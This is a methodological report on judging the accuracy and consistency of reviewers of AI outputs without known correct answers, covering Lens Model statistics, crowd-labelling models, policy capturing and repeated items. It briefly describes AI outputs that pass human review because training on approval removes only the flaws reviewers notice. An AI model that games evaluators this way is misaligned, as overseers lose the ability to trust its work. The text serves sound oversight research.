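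Disagreement is more informative. If two reviewers give different labels to a share d of the items, at most one of them is right on each of those items, so their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − d/2. With only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right each time, so their average accuracy also can't fall below d/2. For example, reviewers who disagree on 20% of items have an average accuracy between 10% and 90%. A team that requires 95% accuracy from each reviewer can then tell that at least one falls short, without knowing the correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes alarms based on this principle. They can't detect errors when the reviewers agree on every item, even if every label is wrong.

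The upper limit also holds with more than two labels. Corrada-Emmanuel reports 80% agreement between human judgements in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two chatbot responses or call a tie. If each comparison has one correct answer, the judges' average accuracy is at most 90%. The limit is meaningless for any comparisons without a correct answer.

### Comparing reviewers with each other

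In 1965 Hammond used the Lens Model to study disagreements between people. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, trace this work, which began during the Cold War. Hammond's idea was that people can disagree because they think differently about a problem, even when their motives don't conflict. Mathematically, the second person's judgements take the place of the criterion:

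r_12 = G_12·R_1·R_2 + C_12·√(1−R_1²)·√(1−R_2²)

Here r_12 is the correlation between the two reviewers' ratings, and R_1 and R_2 are the reviewers' consistencies. G_12 is the correlation between the ratings that their fitted rules predict, and C_12 is the correlation between the residuals from those rules. An analyst can calculate all of these from ratings and cues.

Suppose reviewers A and B each have a colleague with the same rule and the same consistency, and let C_12 be zero.

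| Pair | G_12 | R_1 | R_2 | r_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| A and A's colleague | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B and B's colleague | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

All four people have an achievement of 0.432 in the original example. Someone who judged by agreement would think B and B's colleague were the best team, but they agree because both look only at permissions. If every true answer were reversed, their achievement would be −0.432 and their agreement would still be 0.81. G_12 shows whether two people follow the same rule, but not whether the rule is right.

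A and A's colleague agree in principle but apply their shared rule erratically, which Dhami and Olsson call false disagreement. In false agreement, people with different rules happen to give similar answers. The distinction matters when reviewers meet to discuss their differences. In Brehmer's experiments, researchers trained people to follow different rules, then had them solve problems together. Their rules grew more alike, but they applied them less consistently, so they disagreed almost as much as before. A manager who tracked only r_12 after such a meeting might conclude that it had achieved nothing.

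Correlated cues can raise G_12, as well as G, even when two reviewers attend to different things. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges using five factors, including the judges' cue weights and reliability, and found that the correlation between cues played a central role.

C_12, the correlation between two reviewers' residuals, can reveal gaps in the analyst's list of cues. For example, if two reviewers both spot the dangerous combination of file access and network access, the linear model fits each reviewer's judgments with an R of only 0.82, but their residuals match perfectly (C_12 = 1). Independent lapses would not produce that match, so the reviewers must share something that the model left out, which could be either a correct insight or a mistaken belief.

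Two reviewers can have a low G_12 without either being mistaken. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences between judges as a kind of noise, or unwanted variability. Doherty and colleagues object that such differences often reflect people's goals, values and training, and can be "grounds for honest differences of opinion". The objection applies to safety reviewers who use different standards. Treating their differences as noise would average them away before anyone had decided which standard should apply.

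### Premises that recover more

Asking reviewers to judge the same item twice helps to separate lapses from stable habits. Doherty and colleagues use 1 − R_s² to estimate how much a person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next, but stable habits that the list of cues misses, such as marking down unusual indentation, also lower R_s. Roose and Doherty repeated 25 of their 175 profiles to measure reliability.

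Repeats also put limits on accuracy. Suppose a reviewer's settled answers are right on a share s of the items, and on any occasion the reviewer departs from the settled answer with probability e, whether or not that answer is right. Then

a = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

For a flip rate e of 0.1, accuracy lies between 10% (s = 0) and 90% (s = 1). This assumes that the reviewer has forgotten their first answer and has not changed their mind since. If they remember it, the measured flip rate is too low and the upper limit on accuracy is too high.

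In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model for combining answers from several people when the truth is unknown. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the model's key assumption is that reviewers' answers are independent of each other once an item's true label is fixed. The model is used to estimate how common each true label is and how often each reviewer gives each answer to items with a given true label.

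Even with this assumption, the reversal problem remains. Suppose three reviewers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, equally often on safe and unsafe items, and err independently. The first two would agree on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Reviewers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at exactly the same rates. With independent errors, agreement rates therefore show how far each reviewer's accuracy is from 50%, but not whether it is above or below.

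The premise fails when reviewers share a gap in knowledge, because their shared errors look like competence. It can also fail without a common misconception. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) points out that the Dawid-Skene model assumes each worker has a fixed chance of being right, which is unlikely when some questions are harder than others. Everyone's chance of error rises together on the hard ones.

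The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that reviewers are right more often than not on average. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* notes that several earlier papers require average accuracy to exceed 50% by a fixed margin, and warns that the underlying assumption can fail in practice. In safety review, the assumption is most doubtful for the items that matter most. Once training on human approval has removed the flaws that reviewers notice, reviewers may do far worse than chance on the flawed outputs that remain, even if they do well overall.

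Seeded items, whose answers the organisers know, give a direct estimate of accuracy. If a reviewer gets 40 of 50 right, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Far fewer items are needed if the independence assumption has already narrowed a reviewer's accuracy to either 90% or 10%. Choosing 90% when the reviewer gets at least three of five seeded items right, and 10% otherwise, will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

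However, the result applies to ordinary items only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded items and find them as hard as the ordinary ones. The second condition is hard to meet when the model knows more than its reviewers, as in the cases described at the start. Seeded items have known answers because somebody managed to establish them, so they will tend to be items that people can judge.

**Changed information.** An experimenter can show some reviewers a file that others don't see. If the file changes their judgements, they can use what is in it, and the others were judging without it. This shows that the file affects judgements, but not that it makes them more accurate. If every correct answer were reversed, a shift that had improved accuracy would instead reduce it. To call the shift an improvement, we have to assume that accurate, relevant information moves people towards the truth,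 which may be false if the file is technical and the reviewers misread it. We also have to assume that the experimenter changed nothing else, but handing someone an extra file may suggest that it contains a problem, which could change how carefully they look.

### Evaluators with mistaken beliefs

Reviewers' feedback depends on what they value as well as what they believe about the work. A reviewer who praises code containing a vulnerability may want safe code and have missed the flaw, or may have seen the flaw and liked it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Reversing both leaves behaviour unchanged, so someone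 who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't necessarily resolve it either, because the reversed description is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

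One such assumption, from Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), is that we know what the evaluator believes. They begin with an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes praised the robot when its hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their praise as approval of grasping rather than of what the robot had done.

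Lang and Forré's belief model has four parts. These are a list of features that the evaluator cares about, the true strength of each feature in everything the AI might do, the strength that the evaluator believes each feature has in each observation, and any restrictions on what the evaluator might value. In simplified notation, let λ_k(x) be the true strength of feature k in behaviour x, ε_k(o) its believed strength in observation o, and w_k the value that the evaluator places on it. Then

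true worth of x = Σ λ_k(x)·w_k

feedback on o = Σ ε_k(o)·w_k

We want to infer the true worth of what the AI might do from the feedback. Some changes to the values w may leave the feedback on every observation the same. If any of these changes would alter the true worth of something the AI might do, the feedback is ambiguous. If none would, the feedback determines the worth of everything the AI might do, and Lang and Forré call the belief model complete. The model is complete if every possible λ(x) is a weighted sum of the believed strengths ε(o). If the values are unrestricted, this condition is also necessary.

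In one of their examples, a code evaluator cares about vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The believed strengths below come from that example. The feedback is invented, for an evaluator who values vulnerabilities at −5, syntax errors at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
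| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Block 4 has a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. If we have feedback on only the first four blocks, we can infer from block 4 that validity is worth 3, and then from blocks 1 and 2 that syntax errors are worth −2 and simplicity is worth 1. The value of vulnerabilities could be anything, because the evaluator never believes that one is present. A system that learned from this feedback might even conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities.

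The evaluator does notice the vulnerability in block 5 and rates the block −2, which implies that it values a vulnerability at −5. We can then correct its rating of block 4 from 3 to −2, which is what a valid block with a vulnerability is worth by the evaluator's own values. The error does no harm as long as we know that the evaluator made it.

A restriction on values can replace the fifth block, but only if the restriction is true. If we assumed that the evaluator minds vulnerabilities and syntax errors equally, the first four blocks would give a value of −2 for both, which is wrong even though it fits all the feedback perfectly.

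Lang and Forré distinguish evaluators who don't see everything the AI did (the information limit) from those who see it but can't understand it (the knowledge limit). Their feedback formula treats the two alike because it uses only the resulting belief. It also can't represent lapses, because it assumes that feedback follows exactly from the evaluator's beliefs and values. Someone also has to know that block 4 contains a vulnerability, which is the kind of fact that is missing when there are no correct answers.

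Lang and Forré acknowledge that an evaluator's beliefs are unlikely to be known exactly. They prove that a substitute model is good enough if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of true worth and feedback that the evaluator's real belief model allows. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a highly capable AI model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt or fine-tune that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might have similar blind spots. They call this part of the proposal speculative and don't test it. Even with a perfect imitation, evaluators would have to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time, unless a justified restriction on their values makes up for the missing information.

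## Recovering the rule a reviewer follows from their ratings

A reviewer's ratings show, within limits, which features of an output affect the reviewer's judgement and by how much, but not whether that judgement is right. Psychologists have fitted models to people's judgements for this purpose since the 1960s, a method they call policy capturing. "Judgment analysis" became another common name for the method in the following decades, and the two terms at first meant the same thing, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). The "policy" is the rule the reviewer actually follows, which may differ from the written safety policy their employer asked them to apply.

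### Building the model

The analyst starts by listing cues the reviewer could have noticed. Some come from the written policy, and others from the outputs on which reviewers disagree most. The list should also include features that aren't in the policy, such as length, formatting and tone, because a model of the ratings can't show that a reviewer relies on a cue nobody coded.

Next, someone who hasn't seen the ratings must record whether each cue is present in every output, or how strongly. A coder who knows that a reviewer marked a response unsafe is more likely to call its tone threatening, and the model will then wrongly show that a threatening tone predicts unsafe labels. Software can avoid this problem by calculating the cues without using the ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* for 12 features of chatbot responses, including word count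 and the number of cautionary phrases. The codes should also record facts rather than verdicts. For example, Oesterling and colleagues code whether a text mentions a weapon, but not whether the mention is harmful. Differences between two reviewers' fitted rules then reflect how they weigh the same facts.

The analyst then fits a separate model to each reviewer. For graded ratings this is the regression of Y_s on the cues from the Lens Model. For safe-or-unsafe labels it is usually a logistic regression:

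P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_1·X_1 + … + w_k·X_k))

Here b sets how readily the reviewer calls something unsafe when no cue is present, and each w is the weight the reviewer gives a cue. We want to use the fitted rule to understand how the reviewer judges, though it can also replace the reviewer, as in the bootstrapping described earlier.

Before interpreting the fitted model, the analyst checks how well it predicts the reviewer's answers on items left out of the fitting. That accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if a reviewer calls 80% of outputs safe, a model that always answers "safe" will match the reviewer's answers 80% of the time without capturing the rule behind them.

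The weights come in two forms. A raw weight is the expected change in the rating when a cue rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. A standardised weight expresses both changes in standard deviations, so it depends on how much the cue happened to vary. If all the outputs in a batch are about equally long, even a reviewer who cares a lot about length will have a small standardised weight on it. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for raw weights because they don't change when the correlations between cues change, whereas different measures of importance often conflict once cues are correlated. Raw weights are better for comparing reviewers who saw different batches, but they can't rank cues measured in different units, such as words and permissions. An analyst who wants to know which cue matters most in one batch still needs standardised weights.

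### How many items a reviewer must rate

The precision of a weight depends on more than the number of items. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, works from the usual standard error of a regression weight, which in standardised form is

SE = √( (1 − R²) / ((1 − R_i²)·(m − k − 1)) )

The reviewer rates m items, each described by k cues. R² is the share of variance in the ratings that the whole model explains, and R_i² is the share of variance in cue i that the other cues explain.

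Reviewer A has standardised weights of about 0.59 on unchecked input and 0.11 on permissions, a ratio of about five to one. After 30 items, the standard error of each weight is 0.15, so 30 items are enough to see that unchecked input matters to A, but not to tell whether permissions do. The table applies the formula to ten uncorrelated cues and gives the approximate number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a weight at the usual 5% significance level.

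| True weight | Reviewer with R_s = 0.6 | Reviewer with R_s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 510 | 160 |

If the other cues explain half the variance in the cue of interest, the number of items needed roughly doubles. Yes-or-no labels require even more items because they carry less information than graded ratings.

The table also shows that inconsistency can look like ignorance. A reviewer who gives a cue a weight of 0.1 but applies the rule erratically must rate about three times as many items as a consistent reviewer before the weight can be detected. Many researchers have counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant, which makes erratic reviewers seem to ignore more cues than they do. Beckstead illustrates this with a study of judges who each rated 160 cases with 19 cues. To count as used, a cue had to account for 0.8% of the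 variance in a judge's ratings if the other 18 cues explained 90% of it, but 3.9% if they explained 50%.

A small number of items can reverse a study's conclusion. In 1978 Phelps and Shanteau asked seven livestock judges to rate breeding pigs. When the judges made 128 ratings from written descriptions with 11 cues, they appeared to use 10.1 cues on average. When they rated eight photographs twice each, they appeared to use 0.9. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations between the pigs' characteristics in the photographs. Beckstead recalculated how strongly each cue was related to each judge's ratings and found a stronger relationship for the photographs in 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue. This shows that the significance tests couldn't settle how many cues the judges used in the photographs. It doesn't show that they used every cue, because sixteen ratings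 can produce strong relationships by chance.

### Tests on language-model annotators

Oesterling and colleagues, most of them at Apple, adapted policy capturing to safety labels in what they call Annotator Policy Models (APMs). Their cues are concepts extracted from BeaverTails, a dataset of user prompts and AI responses with safety labels. GPT-4o listed the words and phrases in each text that were relevant to safety. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and had GPT-4o name clusters of related phrases, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. To decide which concepts a text contains, they compared numerical representations of the text and each concept, and set the similarity threshold so that a text has about ten concepts on average.

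Two kinds of model were fitted to each annotator's labels. The first is a logistic regression whose weights can't be negative. In the model of GPT-4o's labels, the concept "weaponry" has a weight of 1.328, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 3.8. The second is a list of rules, each requiring one or more concepts, which predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. One rule for GPT-4o requires both "substances" and "drug consumption methods", and applies to 15.9% of the texts.

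Both kinds treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Oesterling and colleagues reason that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, not because it fails to mention food or travel. This assumption rules out absurd rules, but also some plausible ones. A reviewer who is reassured by a polite tone, a disclaimer or a long, thorough-looking answer gives that cue a negative weight, which an APM cannot represent. This may be the most important kind of mistake to catch in safety review.

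The accuracy tests used five language models as annotators. The table shows how often each kind of APM matched the annotator's labels on held-out texts, and what share of the annotator's "unsafe" labels the rule lists found. The researchers used WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset, to test whether concepts drawn from BeaverTails would transfer.

| Annotator | BeaverTails (drugs and weapons): weights | Rules | Unsafe found by rules | WildGuardMix: weights | Rules | Unsafe found by rules |
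|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 83% | 78% | 74% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 75% | 74% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 47% | 79% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 72% | 77% | 77% | 55% |

The paper's summary gives the accuracy as above 80%, but the weighted models exceed 80% in only three of these ten cases. The rule lists missed between 38% and 52% of the unsafe labels on WildGuardMix, so the captured rules omit much of what made these annotators object. APMs fitted to the datasets' own human labels were 90% accurate on BeaverTails and 76% on WildGuardMix. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the higher figure may reflect more consistent labelling. Neither figure measures how well an APM predicts an individual person's labels.

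As a more direct check, the researchers planted rules and tried to recover them. They had GPT-4o label texts once as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and once as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe, then compared the models fitted to each set of labels. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. The method therefore works when two annotators differ widely on topics that the concept list covers. A subtler difference, such as how much detail makes drug instructions dangerous, would be a harder test.

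Oesterling and colleagues also edited texts to test whether the captured concepts drove the labels. They gave GPT-4o a response that an annotator had called unsafe, along with the concepts and the fitted model, and had it change the text just enough to reverse the model's prediction. The annotator then labelled the new version. Annotators agreed with their models on a majority of the edited texts, with rule lists doing better for the GPT annotators and weights doing better for the Qwen ones. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that APMs capture causes and not just correlations, but the edits don't isolate causes very well. One edit turned instructions for secretly shipping a bomb into instructions for secretly shipping a gift, and almost any sensible annotator would change their label after that, whatever their exact rule. A stricter test would edit concepts to which the model gives no weight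 and check that the label stays the same. Some edits also changed too little, adding only a note that the text was fictional.

### Rules recovered from human ratings

The human ratings came from DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each of 123 raters judged every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings. The users had tried to provoke harmful answers, and the raters were to judge only the chatbot's response. Oesterling and colleagues created new concepts for this dataset, including some for what the user or the chatbot did, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted one rule list to each rater's ratings and another to labels from safety experts, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's list but not in the experts' list.

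Some raters' rules depended on the user's harmful behaviour, even when the chatbot responded safely, because these raters had been judging the whole conversation. Others called a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to follow-up questions on harmful topics. The experts considered both kinds of response safe, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that the written policy was unclear about them, so these raters' view may have been defensible.

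The expert labels helped to find these differences, but the first mistake could be recognised without them. Raters are instructed to judge the response, so a rule based on what the user did breaks the instructions whether or not the rater's labels are correct.

We should have less confidence in a rule recovered for an individual rater than in the results for language models. All the tests of accuracy, planted rules and edited texts used language models, which can label thousands of texts. Each DICES rater labelled 350 conversations, so a rule that applies to 1% of them has to be inferred from three or four labels. The researchers refit models on random subsets of the data 1,000 times and found most weights stable, but these were models of whole demographic groups, not individual raters.

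Chen and colleagues studied many more people, each of whom gave far fewer ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of crowdworkers' conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. Participants rated the quality of the responses, not their safety, but their ratings show what can influence people who read AI outputs.

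Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many points a rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
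| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

In later turns, when participants compared two responses from the same model, length still added 1.84 points, so its effect wasn't only due to better models writing more. But all 12 features together explained only a modest part of people's ratings. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variance, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

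The weights estimated for individual participants were too unreliable to be of much use. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. A statistical model of the whole group still found stable differences between people for several features, so the low correlation doesn't mean that everyone follows the same rule. For length, these differences had a standard deviation of 0.17, against an average weight of 0.23 on the same scale. But the median participant had only six conversations, and for most features a person's weights varied between conversations at least as much as they differed between people. When the researchers simulated data with stable differences of the estimated size, the two halves correlated at only 0.044 for length. Based on that figure and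 the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with more data, each participant would need roughly 150 conversations for a reliability of 0.7.

Personal information did little to improve predictions. A linear model shared by all participants correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. Adding a person's own feature weights lowered this by 0.02 percentage points. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 points, while a shared model that could represent non-linear effects and interactions gained 1.11 points without using any information about the individual. An organisation with a few dozen ratings per reviewer would do better to fit one rule to all of them, and to look for personal rules only among reviewers who have rated hundreds of items. A shared rule can also reveal a mistake that most of the team makes.

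### Stated and actual weights

Asking reviewers what matters to them would take much less work than fitting models. Before their conversations, the PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also gave more weight to a text feature meant to represent it. They detected no such tendency on average (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08).

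Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, yet cautionary phrases had almost no effect on their ratings. The mismatch may be due to the choice of features rather than to participants misunderstanding their own priorities. Cautionary phrases had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought a response was (−0.01), so ignoring the phrases doesn't show that participants ignored safety.

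Chen and colleagues then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model. People who said a quality mattered to them did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on that quality. When the analysis included both kinds of measure, the average effect was 0.85 points for other people's opinions and 0.00 for the text features. The opinions describe a model in general, not the response a participant was rating, so we still can't tell what in the text people responded to.

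Specific requests were more informative about specific features. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The analysis was exploratory, and the keyword rules used to find these requests missed about four in five of them. Still, the result suggests that "Do you mark down long answers?" is a better question for a reviewer than "How important is conciseness?"

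Older studies of self-insight usually found that people claimed to use more cues than regression revealed, but Beckstead shows how much this finding depends on the test for "use". In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe a drug, the average number of cues they appeared to use was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on the significance level. Some cues that people claim to use but regression doesn't find may have weights too small for the study to detect. In other experiments, 7 of 11 students, and later 35 of 77, picked out their own captured rule from a set that included other people's. This may not show self-knowledge, because most of them said they were guided by the pattern of zeros, which the researchers had created by setting every non-significant weight to zero.

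### Comparing a rule with a standard

A captured rule can help us find errors when we have something to compare it with, such as the written instructions given to the DICES raters. Suppose a safety policy says to judge risk by how usable the instructions in a response are, and doesn't mention tone. A reviewer rates 300 responses, and the standardised weights are 0.50 for alarming tone, −0.30 for length and 0.10 for usable instructions. If the cues are uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the last weight runs from 0.01 to 0.19. The reviewer gives usable instructions much less weight than tone, and is more lenient towards longer responses. We can see that this differs from the written policy without knowing which responses are dangerous.

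With the same weights but only 30 responses, the interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.43, which is compatible with both total neglect and moderate use. To show neglect, the analyst needs an interval whose upper end is too low to matter, not just a weight that fails to reach significance.

Past decisions can also provide a standard. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fitted logistic regressions to an organisation's decisions and to those of language models on the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

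cos = Σ a_i·b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The cosine is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, it equals G_12, the measure of whether two people follow the same linear rule. For reviewers A and B it gives the same 0.19 as before. Correlated cues can raise G_12 without affecting the cosine, so the two measures can differ widely.

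The first organisation Weller and Barkett studied was the European Court of Human Rights. They used 1,000 of its decisions on the right to a fair trial, and a language model followed a codebook to code 45 yes-or-no features of the cases. Ten language models then judged the same cases. The cosine similarity between their feature weights and the court's ranged from −0.211 to 0.844, and models with more similar weights agreed with the court's decisions more often (a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts). Telling a model how the court weighted the features raised the similarity by 0.906 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.682 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but models already close to the court gained little.

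The other set of decisions came from a German dataset of consumer credit ratings, where following the organisation's rule is less obviously desirable. The lender's past decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. Five language models had cosine similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. After they received a description of the lender's rule, they gave more weight to ordinary financial cues such as loan length, but not to sex and marital status or foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether training against discrimination caused this. The comparison shows that a model has departed from an organisation's rule, but someone still has to decide whether that rule should be followed. The same is true when a reviewer's weights differ from a senior colleague's.

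The recovered rule can also show how a reviewer's judgements change over time. Laubrock found that Gemma 3 12B's judgements of whether a message came from an AI correlated with word length at −0.04 before further training and 0.24 afterwards. A team could monitor its reviewers in the same way after changing their instructions, using only their ratings and the coded cues.

### What a poor or good fit means

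Inconsistency is only one possible reason that a model predicts a reviewer's ratings badly. In the earlier example of scripts, the analyst codes only file access and network access. Each of the three invented reviewers below has an R_s of 0.82, which leaves a third of the variance in their ratings unexplained.

| What the reviewer does | What would improve the fit |
|---|---|
| Flags a script only if it has both features, every time | A term for the combination |
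| Adds up both features and a third that the analyst didn't code, every time | Coding the third feature |
| Adds up both features, but with random lapses | Nothing the analyst could code |

The analyst can add new cues and combinations of cues to see whether they improve predictions of the reviewer's ratings. The improvement has to appear on held-out items, because ten cues form 45 pairs and some of those will fit the original ratings by chance. If nothing helps, inconsistency becomes more likely, but the reviewer may still be using a cue that nobody thought of. Having the reviewer rate some items twice gives more direct evidence, because only an inconsistent reviewer would change their answers.

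Non-linear rules may not be the main reason for poor fits. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which linear models fitted human judgements well and non-linear parts usually explained little of the variance. It also notes that people become less consistent as the number of cues grows, which is a concern for reviewers of long texts. In PRISM, allowing for non-linear effects improved predictions by 0.76 percentage points over a linear model trained the same way on the same features. In the APM study, the rule lists and the weighted models were always within three percentage points of each other. However, neither analysis tested combinations of cues missing from its list, and in code and agent transcripts a danger often lies in a combination of steps.

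A good fit can also mislead. The fitted rules for the five language models in the credit study predicted the models' own decisions very accurately, ranking a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 91% to 94% of the time. But the simple, stable rules the models followed had little to do with the lender's, and the models agreed with the lender on only 44% to 54% of cases, when tossing a coin would have given 50%.

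A good fit also doesn't prove that the reviewer used the cues in the model. Suppose longer responses also contain more usable detail, and the analyst codes only length. A reviewer who judges by detail alone will seem to judge by length. Coding both would help if length and detail sometimes diverge. If they almost always occur together, the analyst can tell which one the reviewer relies on only by using responses written to separate them.

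Even an accurate rule doesn't show why a reviewer made a mistake. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that APMs show what annotators disagree about but not why. For example, a weight near zero on insecure password methods could mean that the reviewer didn't know about the problem, applied a different standard or never saw the relevant file.

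## Repeating items to measure how stable a reviewer's judgement is

When a fitted rule leaves part of a reviewer's ratings unexplained, an organisation can estimate how much of that part is random by giving the reviewer some of the same items again. A habit the analyst left out of the rule will usually lead to the same rating twice, but a lapse usually won't. If the participants in the MD5 experiment had reviewed the same code again months later, those who had overlooked the line would often have caught it the second time, while those who didn't know MD5 was insecure would probably have missed it again.

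The comparison doesn't require correct answers. For the same reason, it can't detect a mistake that a reviewer makes every time.

### Designing the repeats

The organiser repeats a sample of items among new ones without telling reviewers which are repeats. The sample should range from easy items to hard ones, because almost anyone can give the same answer twice to an easy item. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this design with eight annotators who rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were. Each annotator saw three of their own pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first. The annotators also rated two pairs of identical responses as an attention check.

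The second copies swapped the left and right responses, which shouldn't affect how similar the two are. In preference tasks, swapping helps detect reviewers who simply favour the left-hand response. Such a reviewer would seem perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict themselves on every pair if it were reversed. To tell this habit from ordinary lapses, the organiser can repeat some pairs in the original order and others in reverse. If a reviewer's choices match on 82% of the pairs in the original order and 70% of the reversed pairs, position probably accounts for the difference.

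A reviewer who sees an item again after a few minutes may repeat their first answer from memory, while after several months they may have learned something or adopted a different standard. Using several delays helps to detect both problems. If agreement between the first and repeat answers is high after an hour, lower after a day and steady from then on, the reviewer probably remembered some of their answers in the one-hour test. If agreement keeps falling, their views are probably changing.

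Fatigue can distort the results because a copy always comes later than the original. If every copy falls at the end of a long session, tiredness will make the reviewer look less stable than usual. Placing some originals late in one session and their copies early in the next reduces this problem.

Reviewers can also drift, becoming gradually stricter or more lenient. Drift moves the average rating, whereas random lapses largely cancel out because they raise some ratings and lower others. Neither the correlation between the two rounds nor r_a can detect a uniform shift, so the analyst should also look at the average change between rounds.

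Learning is harder to distinguish from noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), the designated lead of a disability organisation rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community, then rated some of them again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers examined some of the images whose ratings had changed and found several that the rater had scored lower, apparently after noticing a flaw such as an implausible guide dog or a blindfold. They interpret this as learning rather than noise.

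If this explanation is right, the first round contained errors caused by missing knowledge, and the low agreement between rounds comes from the rater correcting them in the second. But a rater who had learned to spot more flaws should have become stricter on average, whereas the overall distribution of scores was broadly similar in both rounds. The second round also had fewer images, so the rater may have looked at each one more carefully.

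### Splitting the unexplained part of graded ratings

Suppose a reviewer rates the same items on two occasions, and we rescale the ratings to have a variance of 1 each time. Each rating is then the sum of three uncorrelated parts:

Y_s = L + H + E

L is the part that follows the fitted linear rule. H is everything else the reviewer does reliably, such as marking down unusual indentation or reacting to a combination of cues. E is the part that changes from one occasion to the next. L and H are the same both times and E takes a new random value, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings, r_tt, equals the variance of L plus the variance of H. The variance of L is R_s², the square of the reviewer's consistency in the Lens Model. The share of variance that the linear rule leaves unexplained therefore splits in two:

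1 − R_s² = (r_tt − R_s²) + (1 − r_tt)

If R_s² = 0.50 and r_tt = 0.80, the linear rule leaves 0.50 of the variance unexplained. Of that 0.50, 0.30 is stable behaviour that the rule doesn't capture, and only 0.20 is random. Without repeats, an analyst might have attributed the whole 0.50 to inconsistency.

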